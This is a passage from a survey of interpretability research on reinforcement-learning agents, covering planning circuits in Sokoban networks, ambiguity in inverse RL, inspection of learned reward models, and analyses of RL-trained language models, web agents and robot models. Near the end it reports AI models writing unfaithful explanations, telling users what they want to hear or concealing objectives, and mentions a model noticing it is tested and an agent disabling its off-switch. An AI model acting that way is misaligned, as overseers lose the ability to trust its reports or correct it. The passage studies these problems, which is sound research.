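After one round, the values are 1.1 for "down" and 1.0 for "right". After three, they are about 1.54 and 0.80, and after five, only "down" is above zero. The real network also limits how large the values can grow, but it breaks ties in the same way, because "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within the first few steps. When the researchers removed the kernels between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

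To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it. The channels for the agent's movement therefore copy the box's path one square higher and add a route from the agent's position to the box. Other channels pick out the first move, which the agent then makes.

Suppose there is a wall in row 3, column 2. The path down the left side reaches row 3 and turns right, but the "right" channel has a negative value at the wall. The kernels that extend paths also carry this negative value back along the path to the box, where it weakens "down" until "right" is stronger. The researchers tested this form of backtracking on positions from 512 levels by making the negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for short-term channels, where negative values also come from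 competition between directions.

This account explains where the plan comes from, which the probes and interventions did not. It also shows that a network trained without a model of the environment has learned part of one, since its kernels encode which square a box reaches after each push.

### Does this count as planning?

Whether DRC agents plan depends on the definition of planning. They had many of the characteristics of a planner in 2019, by the behavioural standard of Guez and colleagues. They also meet the three conditions set by Bush and colleagues, if ruling out blocked routes counts as evaluating plans. Evidence that the agent kept paths that ran through walls, or that changing the map had no effect on it, would have counted against this conclusion.

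Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguished planning from search. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions. Search requires an agent to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search, because they found no sign of several plans existing at once and could not find a value for each plan in the activations.

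The 2025 work answers the first of these points, because it shows two routes in the activations at once and a mechanism that selects one. It is less clear whether this mechanism compares the routes' values. A shorter route is usually selected because its two ends meet sooner, and it then suppresses the alternatives. To separate the effect of a path's length from that of how soon its ends meet, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. An agent that compared expected rewards, like the look-ahead agent in the corridor, would have chosen the shorter path, since every step reduces the reward.

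Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a learned system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They regard the activations in the path channels as a learned value function that ignores the cost of steps, a difference from the training reward that they consider harmless. Their claim is stronger than the experiments require. The experiments show that the network constructs routes, rejects impossible ones and settles conflicts between the rest. This is more than a table of learned responses, but it need not involve a general ability to pursue whatever earns the most reward.

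### Other networks, larger boards and other games

The DRC has no built-in planning algorithm, but its design may have made planning easier to learn. Its memory is laid out like the board, its kernels connect neighbouring squares, and it can repeat a computation before acting, so it is well suited to drawing paths on a grid. Guez and colleagues' network without a board-shaped memory solved only 74% of levels.

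The repeated ticks don't seem to be essential to planning. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC with nine layers and a single tick, and in a ResNet. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a ResNet had a plan that affected its actions. But these networks process the board as a grid, so the results don't show whether a network without that structure would plan.

The 2025 study also found path channels, kernels that extend them and competition between directions in four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained separately, so the mechanism doesn't depend on a single training run. However, the three studies of the network's internals are not entirely independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the non-profit FAR.AI, is an author of all of them.

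Sokoban is also unusually convenient for studying planning, because the agent sees the whole board, each push has a predictable result, and a plan fits naturally on a map. The researchers could at least test larger boards by replacing the part of the network that only accepts a 10 × 10 grid. The network then solved simple zigzag levels of up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on bigger ones. Activations in the path channels faded as a path grew longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 × 25. This is good evidence for their explanation, since the fix followed from it. Larger multipliers made the activations unstable, and paths could get stuck in loops.

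There is less evidence from other games. Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents played several of them well, including a simplified version of Pac-Man, but did not look inside the networks. Bush and colleagues trained probes on an agent for the Pac-Man game and describe the results as preliminary. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

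Even for Sokoban, the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then returning to the first, but the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which path the network chooses, even when the best solution stays the same.

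## Explaining the reward: inverse reinforcement learning and learned reward models

A Sokoban agent's plan explains its next push but not the purpose of the plan. Some researchers think an agent's goal best explains its behavior, so they want to inspect the reward function instead of the policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give the example of a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the friend's turns but can predict the destination. Similarly, an agent's objective may be much simpler than its way of achieving it. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow because agents will become more capable while human objectives stay about as complex as they are now.

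If only the agent's behaviour is available, an observer can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward that would explain it. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, which mathematically limits what IRL can establish. If developers have already trained a reward model, from demonstrations or human feedback, researchers can examine the model itself to find out what it rewards. This is more practical than IRL, but few researchers have tried it.

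### Many rewards for one policy

In the corridor, rewards of 10 and 5 explain the agent's behaviour as well as 1 and 0.5 do. This ambiguity is harmless, since both versions describe an agent that prefers the left end. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, causes more trouble. It starts with any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

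R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, explain why this never changes which policy is best. In the return from a starting state s₀, each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = G − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends, the potential of the final state must be 0. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. The proof doesn't depend on how actions lead to new states, so it holds in any environment with the same states.

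For the corridor at γ = 0.9, let Φ be 1 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 4 and 0 at both ends. The two rewards are then:

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.5 | −0.31 |

Someone who read R would conclude that the agent's goal is to reach an end of the corridor, preferably the left one, while someone who read R′ would conclude that it has no particular goal except to avoid moving right. Yet the agent walks left from every cell under both rewards. In cell 4, going left is worth 0.81 and going right 0.5 under R, compared with 0 and −0.31 under R′, so going left is better by 0.31 under both.

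Other rewards fit the behaviour only by coincidence, and more observation can rule them out. For example, a penalty of 1 for every move to the right, with no other rewards, also makes the agent walk left. Suppose the experimenter installs a door, so that moving right from cell 4 leads straight to cell 1. Under R, going right then gives 1 at once, which is better than the 0.81 from going left. Under R′, going right gives 1 + 0 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is better than the 0 from going left. An agent with R or R′ would therefore use the door, while an agent with the penalty would still go left. No experiment of this kind can separate R from R′.

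Shaping also makes it harder to tell ends from means, a distinction Mallah wanted researchers to identify in inferred human goals. A shaped reward can include a bonus for getting closer to a target, as Lunar Lander's does by design. An observer who knows only the resulting optimal behaviour can't tell whether the agent values getting closer in itself or only arriving.

IRL algorithms need extra assumptions to return a single answer, so part of the resulting explanation comes from the algorithm rather than the agent. Some early algorithms chose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Many later ones assume that people choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each action's value, which makes better actions more likely but allows for mistakes.

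### When the agent may be irrational

These examples assume that the agent acts in its own best interest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into policies and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer knows only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

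Every reward then fits every policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Someone who always walks left in the corridor may want the larger reward and plan well. They may instead want nothing and walk left out of habit, or hate the larger reward and plan so badly that they always choose the worst action by their own standards.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the stranger ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. "This person does π whatever they want" is almost as simple as the policy, whereas a realistic account of someone's desires and biases takes more to write down. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the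 example of the person who hates the reward, adds little more than two minus signs to an explanation.

The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or rationality, which observation alone can't supply.

Their paper is about people. Developers know much more about an agent they have trained, including the reward they used, but the ambiguity still arises when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin could have been competently pursuing the end of the level or incompetently pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation offers a way to choose between such explanations, but it also requires assuming a prior probability for each reward function.

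A reward may also be too general to explain a single decision. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to IRL and proposes INTERPOLE, a readable model of experts' decisions. It represents a doctor's beliefs as probabilities that a patient is healthy, mildly impaired or has dementia, and estimates how the doctor updates them and which beliefs lead the doctor to order a scan. The researchers applied it to the records of 1,737 patients. Seven of the nine clinicians they consulted preferred its description of the policy to a reward function. The researchers also simulated a doctor who trusted a test too much. INTERPOLE correctly found that this doctor diagnosed a patient as healthy at about 90% confidence. A method that first estimated the test's true reliability reproduced similar behaviour but put the threshold at about 70%.

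### What learned rewards relied on

Developers usually check a reward model by training an agent on it and watching how the agent behaves. This takes a lot of compute, and if the agent does badly, they can't tell whether the reward model or the agent's training is at fault. Examining the reward model directly could reveal a fault before any agent learns from it.

Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos made an early attempt in 2019. According to Michaud and colleagues, they fitted decision trees to a reward function, then measured which features mattered overall and which mattered in a particular state. They proposed trusting the explanation if the two feature rankings agreed. As with other methods that explain by imitation, the trees may leave out the fault a developer is looking for.

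Michaud and colleagues therefore applied saliency maps to the reward networks themselves. They believed they were the first to use interpretability methods for neural networks on reward functions. In one experiment, an agent moves around a small grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which is in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The reward network takes two pictures, one from before a move and one from after. To calculate the reward correctly, it has to find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent covers it in the second.

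The saliency maps showed that the first picture had almost no effect on the network's output. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal was visible in the second picture and 1 otherwise. This works in training because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. They tested the guess with hand-edited pictures. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of them, the output was close to 0.

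Even in a grid with two goals, agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal earned about 0 and every other step earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The shortcut would fail badly in other environments. For example, if touching an object removed all the goals from the grid, the agent would learn to touch it.

They also trained reward networks for two Atari games and made saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The most important region was the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest. The regions differ because Seaquest updates the score in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting a change in the digits. Breakout updates the score one frame later.

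When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the output of the Breakout network stayed the same and the output of the Seaquest network became much noisier, as the maps suggested. But the maps didn't predict how well agents would learn from these rewards:

| Game | Score display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
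| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score lowered the return from the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout, where the network's output hadn't changed. These figures have no margins of error, so the comparison between the games may not be reliable. Still, the noisy Seaquest reward remained usable without the score, which had seemed to be the most important feature.

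Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency maps treat all changes in a reward model's output as equally important. Doubling every reward changes the output greatly but leaves the best policy unchanged, while a tiny change that reverses the order of the two best outcomes can change the policy completely. They conclude that explaining rewards may require different methods from explaining policies.

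Their networks also had an easy task because they learned directly from examples of the true reward. Rewards inferred from demonstrations or human feedback are likely to contain more errors.

### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

Jenner and Gleave turned the ambiguity of rewards into a tool. If many rewards produce the same behaviour, researchers can search among them for one that is easy to read. Their method, "preprocessing", looks for the potential Φ that minimises

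average of | R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

One version of the method favours rewards that are zero or nearly zero for most moves, so a person has only a few to think about. A second version favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The method works on any reward model because it uses only the model's outputs.

They first tried preprocessing on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square. They disguised this reward by adding either shaping based on the distance to the goal or random shaping that made a picture of the reward unintelligible. In both cases, preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original.

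The less natural description can also score better under the formula. In the corridor, the absolute values of the six rewards add up to 1.5 under R and 0.67 under R′, so preprocessing would not return "1 at the left end and 0.5 at the right". Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several versions of a reward, each the simplest by a different measure, and don't claim that one formula can define what is readable.

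The results were worse for rewards learned by a network. The researchers trained some from simulated preferences between pairs of recordings and others by adversarial IRL, which learns from demonstrations by training a reward function and a policy against each other. In the grid, the preference-based rewards still looked very noisy after preprocessing, though the goal was somewhat easier to see. The rewards from adversarial IRL were even further from the true reward. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, preprocessing made the learned rewards considerably simpler but left some noise.

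The noise that remained in the learned rewards after preprocessing was probably error, because preprocessing had removed the shaping almost completely when the underlying reward was simple. A developer could therefore use preprocessing to separate harmless differences from real faults. But Jenner and Gleave judged the plots' readability themselves and did not test it with users. They also warn that two rewards with the same best policy may not be equally easy to learn from, so an agent may behave differently depending on which one it is trained on.

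### Correcting a reward through its explanations

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to choose between rewards that fit the same data. In its example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for a person walking dogs. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for anything on the road. Without an explanation, people will find out which reward the car has learned only when it meets a dog on its own, and by then it may be too late.

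Their framework, REVEALE, starts with an IRL method that learns from recordings ranked from better to worse. It then works as follows:

1. The system picks the most probable reward and explains its value in a familiar situation by listing how much each feature contributes.
2. A tester approves or rejects the explanation. A low weight for "dog", for instance, would be a reason to reject it.
3. If the tester rejects it, the system shows an explanation from another reward that fits the recordings, and the tester chooses the better of the two.
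4. The system updates the probabilities of the rewards to match the tester's choices, and repeats the process until an explanation passes every test.

The wrong weight is already visible when the dog is with a person, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a dog alone on the road.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each feature's contribution can be its weight. One completely correct explanation from the tester would then determine the whole reward. Choosing between two explanations provides less information, but under idealised assumptions each choice halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would eliminate over 99% of it.

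Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five simulated domains where the recordings were misleading or incomplete. The table gives the average reward in new situations, using explanations that the tester ranked in pairs:

| Domain | Problem with the recordings | IRL alone | With signed contributions | With saliency maps | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
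| Dog Walk | Dogs are always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava Land | There is no lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | Roads with good phone reception have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coin Rush | Coins and enemies never change colour | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

More recordings did not solve the problem, because they contained no new kinds of situation. The accuracy of the IRL methods stopped improving after 128 recordings for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the others.

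Saliency maps failed in Dog Walk and Lava Land because they show only the size of a feature's effect, not whether the effect is good or bad. A tester could confirm that dogs mattered without noticing that the reward had the wrong sign. In Dog Walk, saliency maps led to worse results than no explanations.

The testers in these experiments appear to have been simulated, with perfect knowledge of the true reward. Real people would make mistakes, and the method works only if they can understand the features. It would be harder to apply to a reward model that takes in raw images or text.

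### Explanations of rewards that IRL has produced

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), studied a reward function learned with adversarial IRL in a simulated burning building, where the player must rescue seven people and fight the fire. Each explanation shows two short sequences of moves from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

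Wehner and colleagues measured how much these pairs reveal by training a second neural network on 800 of them to predict the rewards of new sequences. Its predictions were much better when an algorithm had chosen informative pairs than when the pairs were random. But the predictions' correlation with the true outputs of the reward function was at most 0.60, so they accounted for at most 36% of the variation. The reward function was noisy and often gave different rewards in situations that looked alike. Wehner and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

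Another option is to make the reward readable from the start. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write reward functions as code and improve them through repeated selection until they account for an expert's demonstrations. They report accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid-world tasks with written instructions, and operating an Android phone. Developers can read such a reward and test it line by line. It is still only one of many rewards that fit the demonstrations, but a condition such as "only if a person is with the dog" is easier to notice in code than in a network's weights.

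The literature on explaining learned rewards is very small. In 2022, Jenner and Gleave knew of only a handful of papers, and considerably more on policies. In 2024, Wehner and colleagues cited ten works on making reward functions understandable, about half of them on rewards that are readable by design. They named Michaud and colleagues as the only others to have tried to interpret deep, learned rewards, although Jenner and Gleave had also examined learned rewards. A search of a preprint archive for papers since 2024 returned four results, of which only those by Wehner and colleagues and Sapora and colleagues were on the subject. One search will have missed some work, but the literature would have to be many times larger to approach the 250 or so papers that Saulières found on explaining RL in general.

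### Reward models for language models

The most widely used learned rewards are now the ones developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the opacity of these reward models a key limitation of this training and suggests using IRL to reconstruct the objectives behind people's behaviour. That approach would face the same ambiguities as IRL in the corridor.

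Two other papers, *SAFER* (2025) and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), use sparse autoencoders to look inside the reward model. *SAFER* notes that earlier research with sparse autoencoders was mostly about models that generate text, leaving a significant gap for reward models.

Reward models are in one respect a convenient subject for this method. A typical one is a language model whose last step multiplies a list of activations, h, by a list of weights, w, to produce a single score. If a sparse autoencoder approximates h as a sum of features, each with a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ, the score is approximately

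score ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + a constant

Each term is the contribution of one feature. The result resembles the reward decomposition of Juozapaitis and colleagues, except that nobody chose the categories in advance and people have to work out what each feature means. For example, a reward model might score two answers to a question about medicine as follows, with invented numbers:

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Difference |
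|---|---|---|---|
| Medical topic | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Warning about the dose | 1.2 | 0.1 | +1.1 |
| Polite tone | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |

The medical topic contributes most to both scores but has no effect on which answer scores higher. A reward model can add any amount that depends only on the question without changing how it ranks the answers, just as shaping can change every return from a starting state by the same amount. Looking only at the largest contributions would repeat the mistake that Michaud and colleagues found with saliency maps. It is more useful to look at how the contributions differ between the two answers. Here, a polite tone makes up for more than half of the value of the missing warning. A developer might want to correct this before training a language model on these scores.

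## The view that the question now belongs to language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models now browse websites, write code and operate other software, and related models control robot arms. Developers train these models first to predict text and then by RL, a stage that *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls routine. On this view, studying the internals of such models continues the work that safety researchers asked for in 2017, and people who worry that an agent might disable its off-switch should look inside agents with access to real computers rather than one that pushes boxes around a grid.

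More capable models also make more questions possible to study. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says researchers can now investigate what happens when a model notices that someone is testing it, which they couldn't do a year earlier.

The argument against this view is that most of this research isn't about agents. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that most successful explanations of language models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They say existing work on sequences of decisions is limited to toy environments or static settings. An explanation of how a model completes one sentence, like an explanation of an image classifier, leaves out the delayed consequences that make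 agents harder to explain.

### How a language model differs from a game agent

The terms used for the corridor also apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely. GRPO doesn't train a value network, so it doesn't produce the Q-values that reward decomposition and HIGHLIGHTS use.

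An agent that uses tools also takes actions that span several tokens. It writes out a tool call, such as a click on a web page, and the page that loads becomes part of the next state. To explain one click, researchers may need to account for dozens of tokens and several earlier clicks.

Pretraining adds another complication, because researchers have to separate what a language model learned during RL from what it already knew. The Sokoban networks started with random weights, so all their representations came from RL. A language model can also write out its reasoning before it acts, and that text reads like an explanation whether or not it is faithful.

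### What RL changed in a maths model

Du and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to track a language model's features through RL training. When a separate autoencoder is trained on each saved copy of the model, the features come out in an arbitrary order, so researchers cannot tell which ones correspond. Du and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the copies, including the one from before RL, and then kept it fixed, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track.

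Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has about 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. They trained it on maths problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved 13 copies. The model received a reward only if its answer was correct and inside the required markers. The autoencoder rewrote the 1,536 activations at one point in the network using at most 32 of 12,288 features. The researchers measured how much each feature f changed by its drift,

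Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(t) is the feature's average activation at step t and T is the last step. A feature that averaged 0.10 before RL and 0.16 afterwards would have a drift of 0.06.

Most of the change was in about ten features and was concentrated near the output. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. Elsewhere the paper lists drifts of up to 0.81 for individual features without reconciling the two sets of figures, so the trend across layers is more informative than the size of the drifts. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

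The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. RL seemed to have changed how the model laid out its solutions more than how it understood the problems.

To test whether these features caused the improvement, the researchers went back to the model from before RL and added the directions of the strengthened features to its activations x:

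x′ = x + α Σ d_f

Here d_f is the direction of feature f and α sets the strength of the change. They scored the answers in three ways:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, steered with α = 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Before RL, steered with α = 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
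| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering at the right strength reproduced the whole gain in the first column. The abstract gives the share as around 80%, but the paper doesn't derive that figure. The rise in correct answers regardless of format, from 27.5% to 30.8%, is well within the margin of error, so the short training run mainly taught the model to format its answers as the reward required. In one problem about DVDs, the original model correctly got 7 but left out the required markers. After RL, it did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

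Another 2,000 steps of training had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. To find out whether such gains involve new abilities, the researchers took 29 school-level problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They let the pre-RL model try each problem 64 times. It succeeded in 23.5% of attempts and solved all 29 problems at least once. For these problems, RL had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

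Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, while RL raised it by about 34. The trained model kept these features active as it wrote, whereas in the original model they faded. The researchers therefore found something the arithmetic depends on, but not the process that sustains it.

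In one long training run, the model's solutions to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high, because it had learned to give only the answer. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features were still active, so the short solutions did not mean it had lost the ability to reason.

The formatting pattern also appeared in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but tests that removed features from those models were inconclusive. The main drift figures were measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Since each problem needs only one answer, the study doesn't address how an agent chooses a series of actions in response to its surroundings.

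### A language model that plays Tic-Tac-Toe

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) is closer to the earlier research on games. Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose moves in Tic-Tac-Toe, a game small enough for a computer to find the best moves in every position.

Formatting explained little of the improvement here. Models without this training chose a best move only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, even when the researchers forced them to use the required format. The trained models chose one 27% to 76% of the time. This result probably differs from Du and colleagues' because their model could already solve many of its maths problems, while these models could hardly play.

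Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text, then mapped the game positions with t-SNE, as Zahavy and colleagues had done for Atari. They measured how clearly each concept separated the positions along the map's main axis. The F-statistic below compares the differences between groups of positions with the differences inside them, so a higher number means a clearer separation. The figures are for layer 12 of the best-performing model:

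| Concept | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| How far the game has progressed | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Which positions are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 |

They concluded that RL had taught the models to make better use of information already in the prompt but had done little to improve their grasp of strategy. Consistent with this, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in sentences. The same model chose matching moves only about 57% of the time on boards that were rotations or reflections of one another.

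The maps are weaker evidence than the behaviour. The main axis of a map shows what varies most among the activations, and a model could use a strategic concept that accounts for less of the variation. The score for strategic situations also more than doubled. The maps don't show how the best model chose well 63.6% of the time in positions with at least five legal moves, compared with 39.2% for random legal moves.

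Nagar and Tan also gave the models boards that can't occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly in every layer, but the models still chose ordinary moves, so they apparently didn't use this information.

### A web agent that clicks on things that aren't there

Aghzal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent to carry out tasks on live websites, with up to ten interactions per task. At each step, the prompt listed the available actions, and the agent had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, when it could have clicked on "Shop". Many of these mistakes involved imaginary buttons or boxes for searching and exploring, which suggests that the agent had settled on a strategy that didn't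 fit the page.

The researchers trained probes to predict the mistakes. A probe that read layer 18 at the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, had an AUC of 0.80. Given a random invalid action and a random valid one, the probe would rate the invalid one as more likely to be a mistake 80% of the time.

They then changed the activations along the direction a probe had learned. The best version corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At those rates, the agent would make about 10 invalid choices in every 100 instead of 33. But when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, the probes became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction evidently depended on the format of the list as well as the mistake.

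Attempts to find the mechanism were less successful:

- **Components.** The best combination of changes to attention heads and feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately, corrected only 8.9% of the invalid actions. No single component accounted for them.
- **Inputs.** In an example where the agent chose "Search", corrupting the list of actions lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when the researchers corrupted the task description. This shows that the list matters, but not what in the list led to the choice. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its record of earlier actions.
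- **Comparisons.** Activation patching, which worked on Leela, needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Removing the valid action that the agent had chosen made it invent one only 38% of the time. After that single step, the two runs had diverged too far to compare.
- **Features.** A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text found no features with a clear connection to the mistakes.

Aghzal and colleagues attribute these failures to the standard tools' assumptions that a few components account for most of the model's behavior and that the input stays comparable from one step to the next. Their results support the opposing case in one respect, since methods that succeed on fixed inputs did much worse on a working agent. The results also rebut part of that case, because the researchers could predict and change the agent's decisions without knowing how it made them. The study covers one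 kind of mistake in one fairly small model, which the researchers used as released, without training it by RL to browse the web.

### Steering a robot through its concepts

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of robots doing tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) asked whether concepts learned from images and text still affect how the robot moves. Their models learned by imitation, not RL, but choose actions step by step, as an RL agent does.

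The method relies on the fact that the output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The input x determines the weights fᵢ but not the vectors wᵢ. Each vector makes some tokens more likely, so people can interpret it by reading the tokens it promotes most. In a sample of ten vectors per layer, about as many had a recognisable pattern after the robot training as before it, even though the trained model outputs only movements. The researchers then picked groups of vectors with a shared theme, such as "slow", and set their weights to a fixed value while the model was running.

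In simulation, they steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, through ten tasks that involved moving objects. The robot's arm moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from negligible to large. They then used a smaller model, π0-FAST, to control a real robot arm. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths as the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, but the "high" vectors made little difference. In a test of speed, only the "slow" vectors worked. Random vectors had almost no effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

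In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done at each step, so the test doesn't show how a steered robot would behave over a whole task. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. Their experiments show that activating these concepts can influence movement, but not whether the robot relies on "slow" when it slows down by itself. Testing that would require removing the concept.

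### Written reasoning as an explanation

Suppose a language model controls the corridor agent and writes "The lamp is on, so the larger reward is on the left" before it moves. This is more likely to be the real reason than an explanation written afterwards, because the sentence is part of the model's input when it chooses the move. But the model could also have chosen the move before writing the sentence. In the web study, a probe could often predict that the agent was about to make a mistake before the agent had written anything.

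In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite several studies, including work from 2025 and 2026, which found that a model's explanation of itself can be coherent without reflecting its computation. For example, a model may recall a memorised answer and then write out a derivation it didn't use. They attribute this partly to pretraining, which teaches models how people explain their reasoning, and partly to RL, which can reward an explanation for being convincing. Mallah, Krakovna, and Leike and colleagues had all raised versions of this concern by 2018.

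Models can also be overconfident in their explanations, or contradict themselves when someone rephrases the question. Barez and colleagues add that a model may give the account it expects a user to like, or conceal its objectives.

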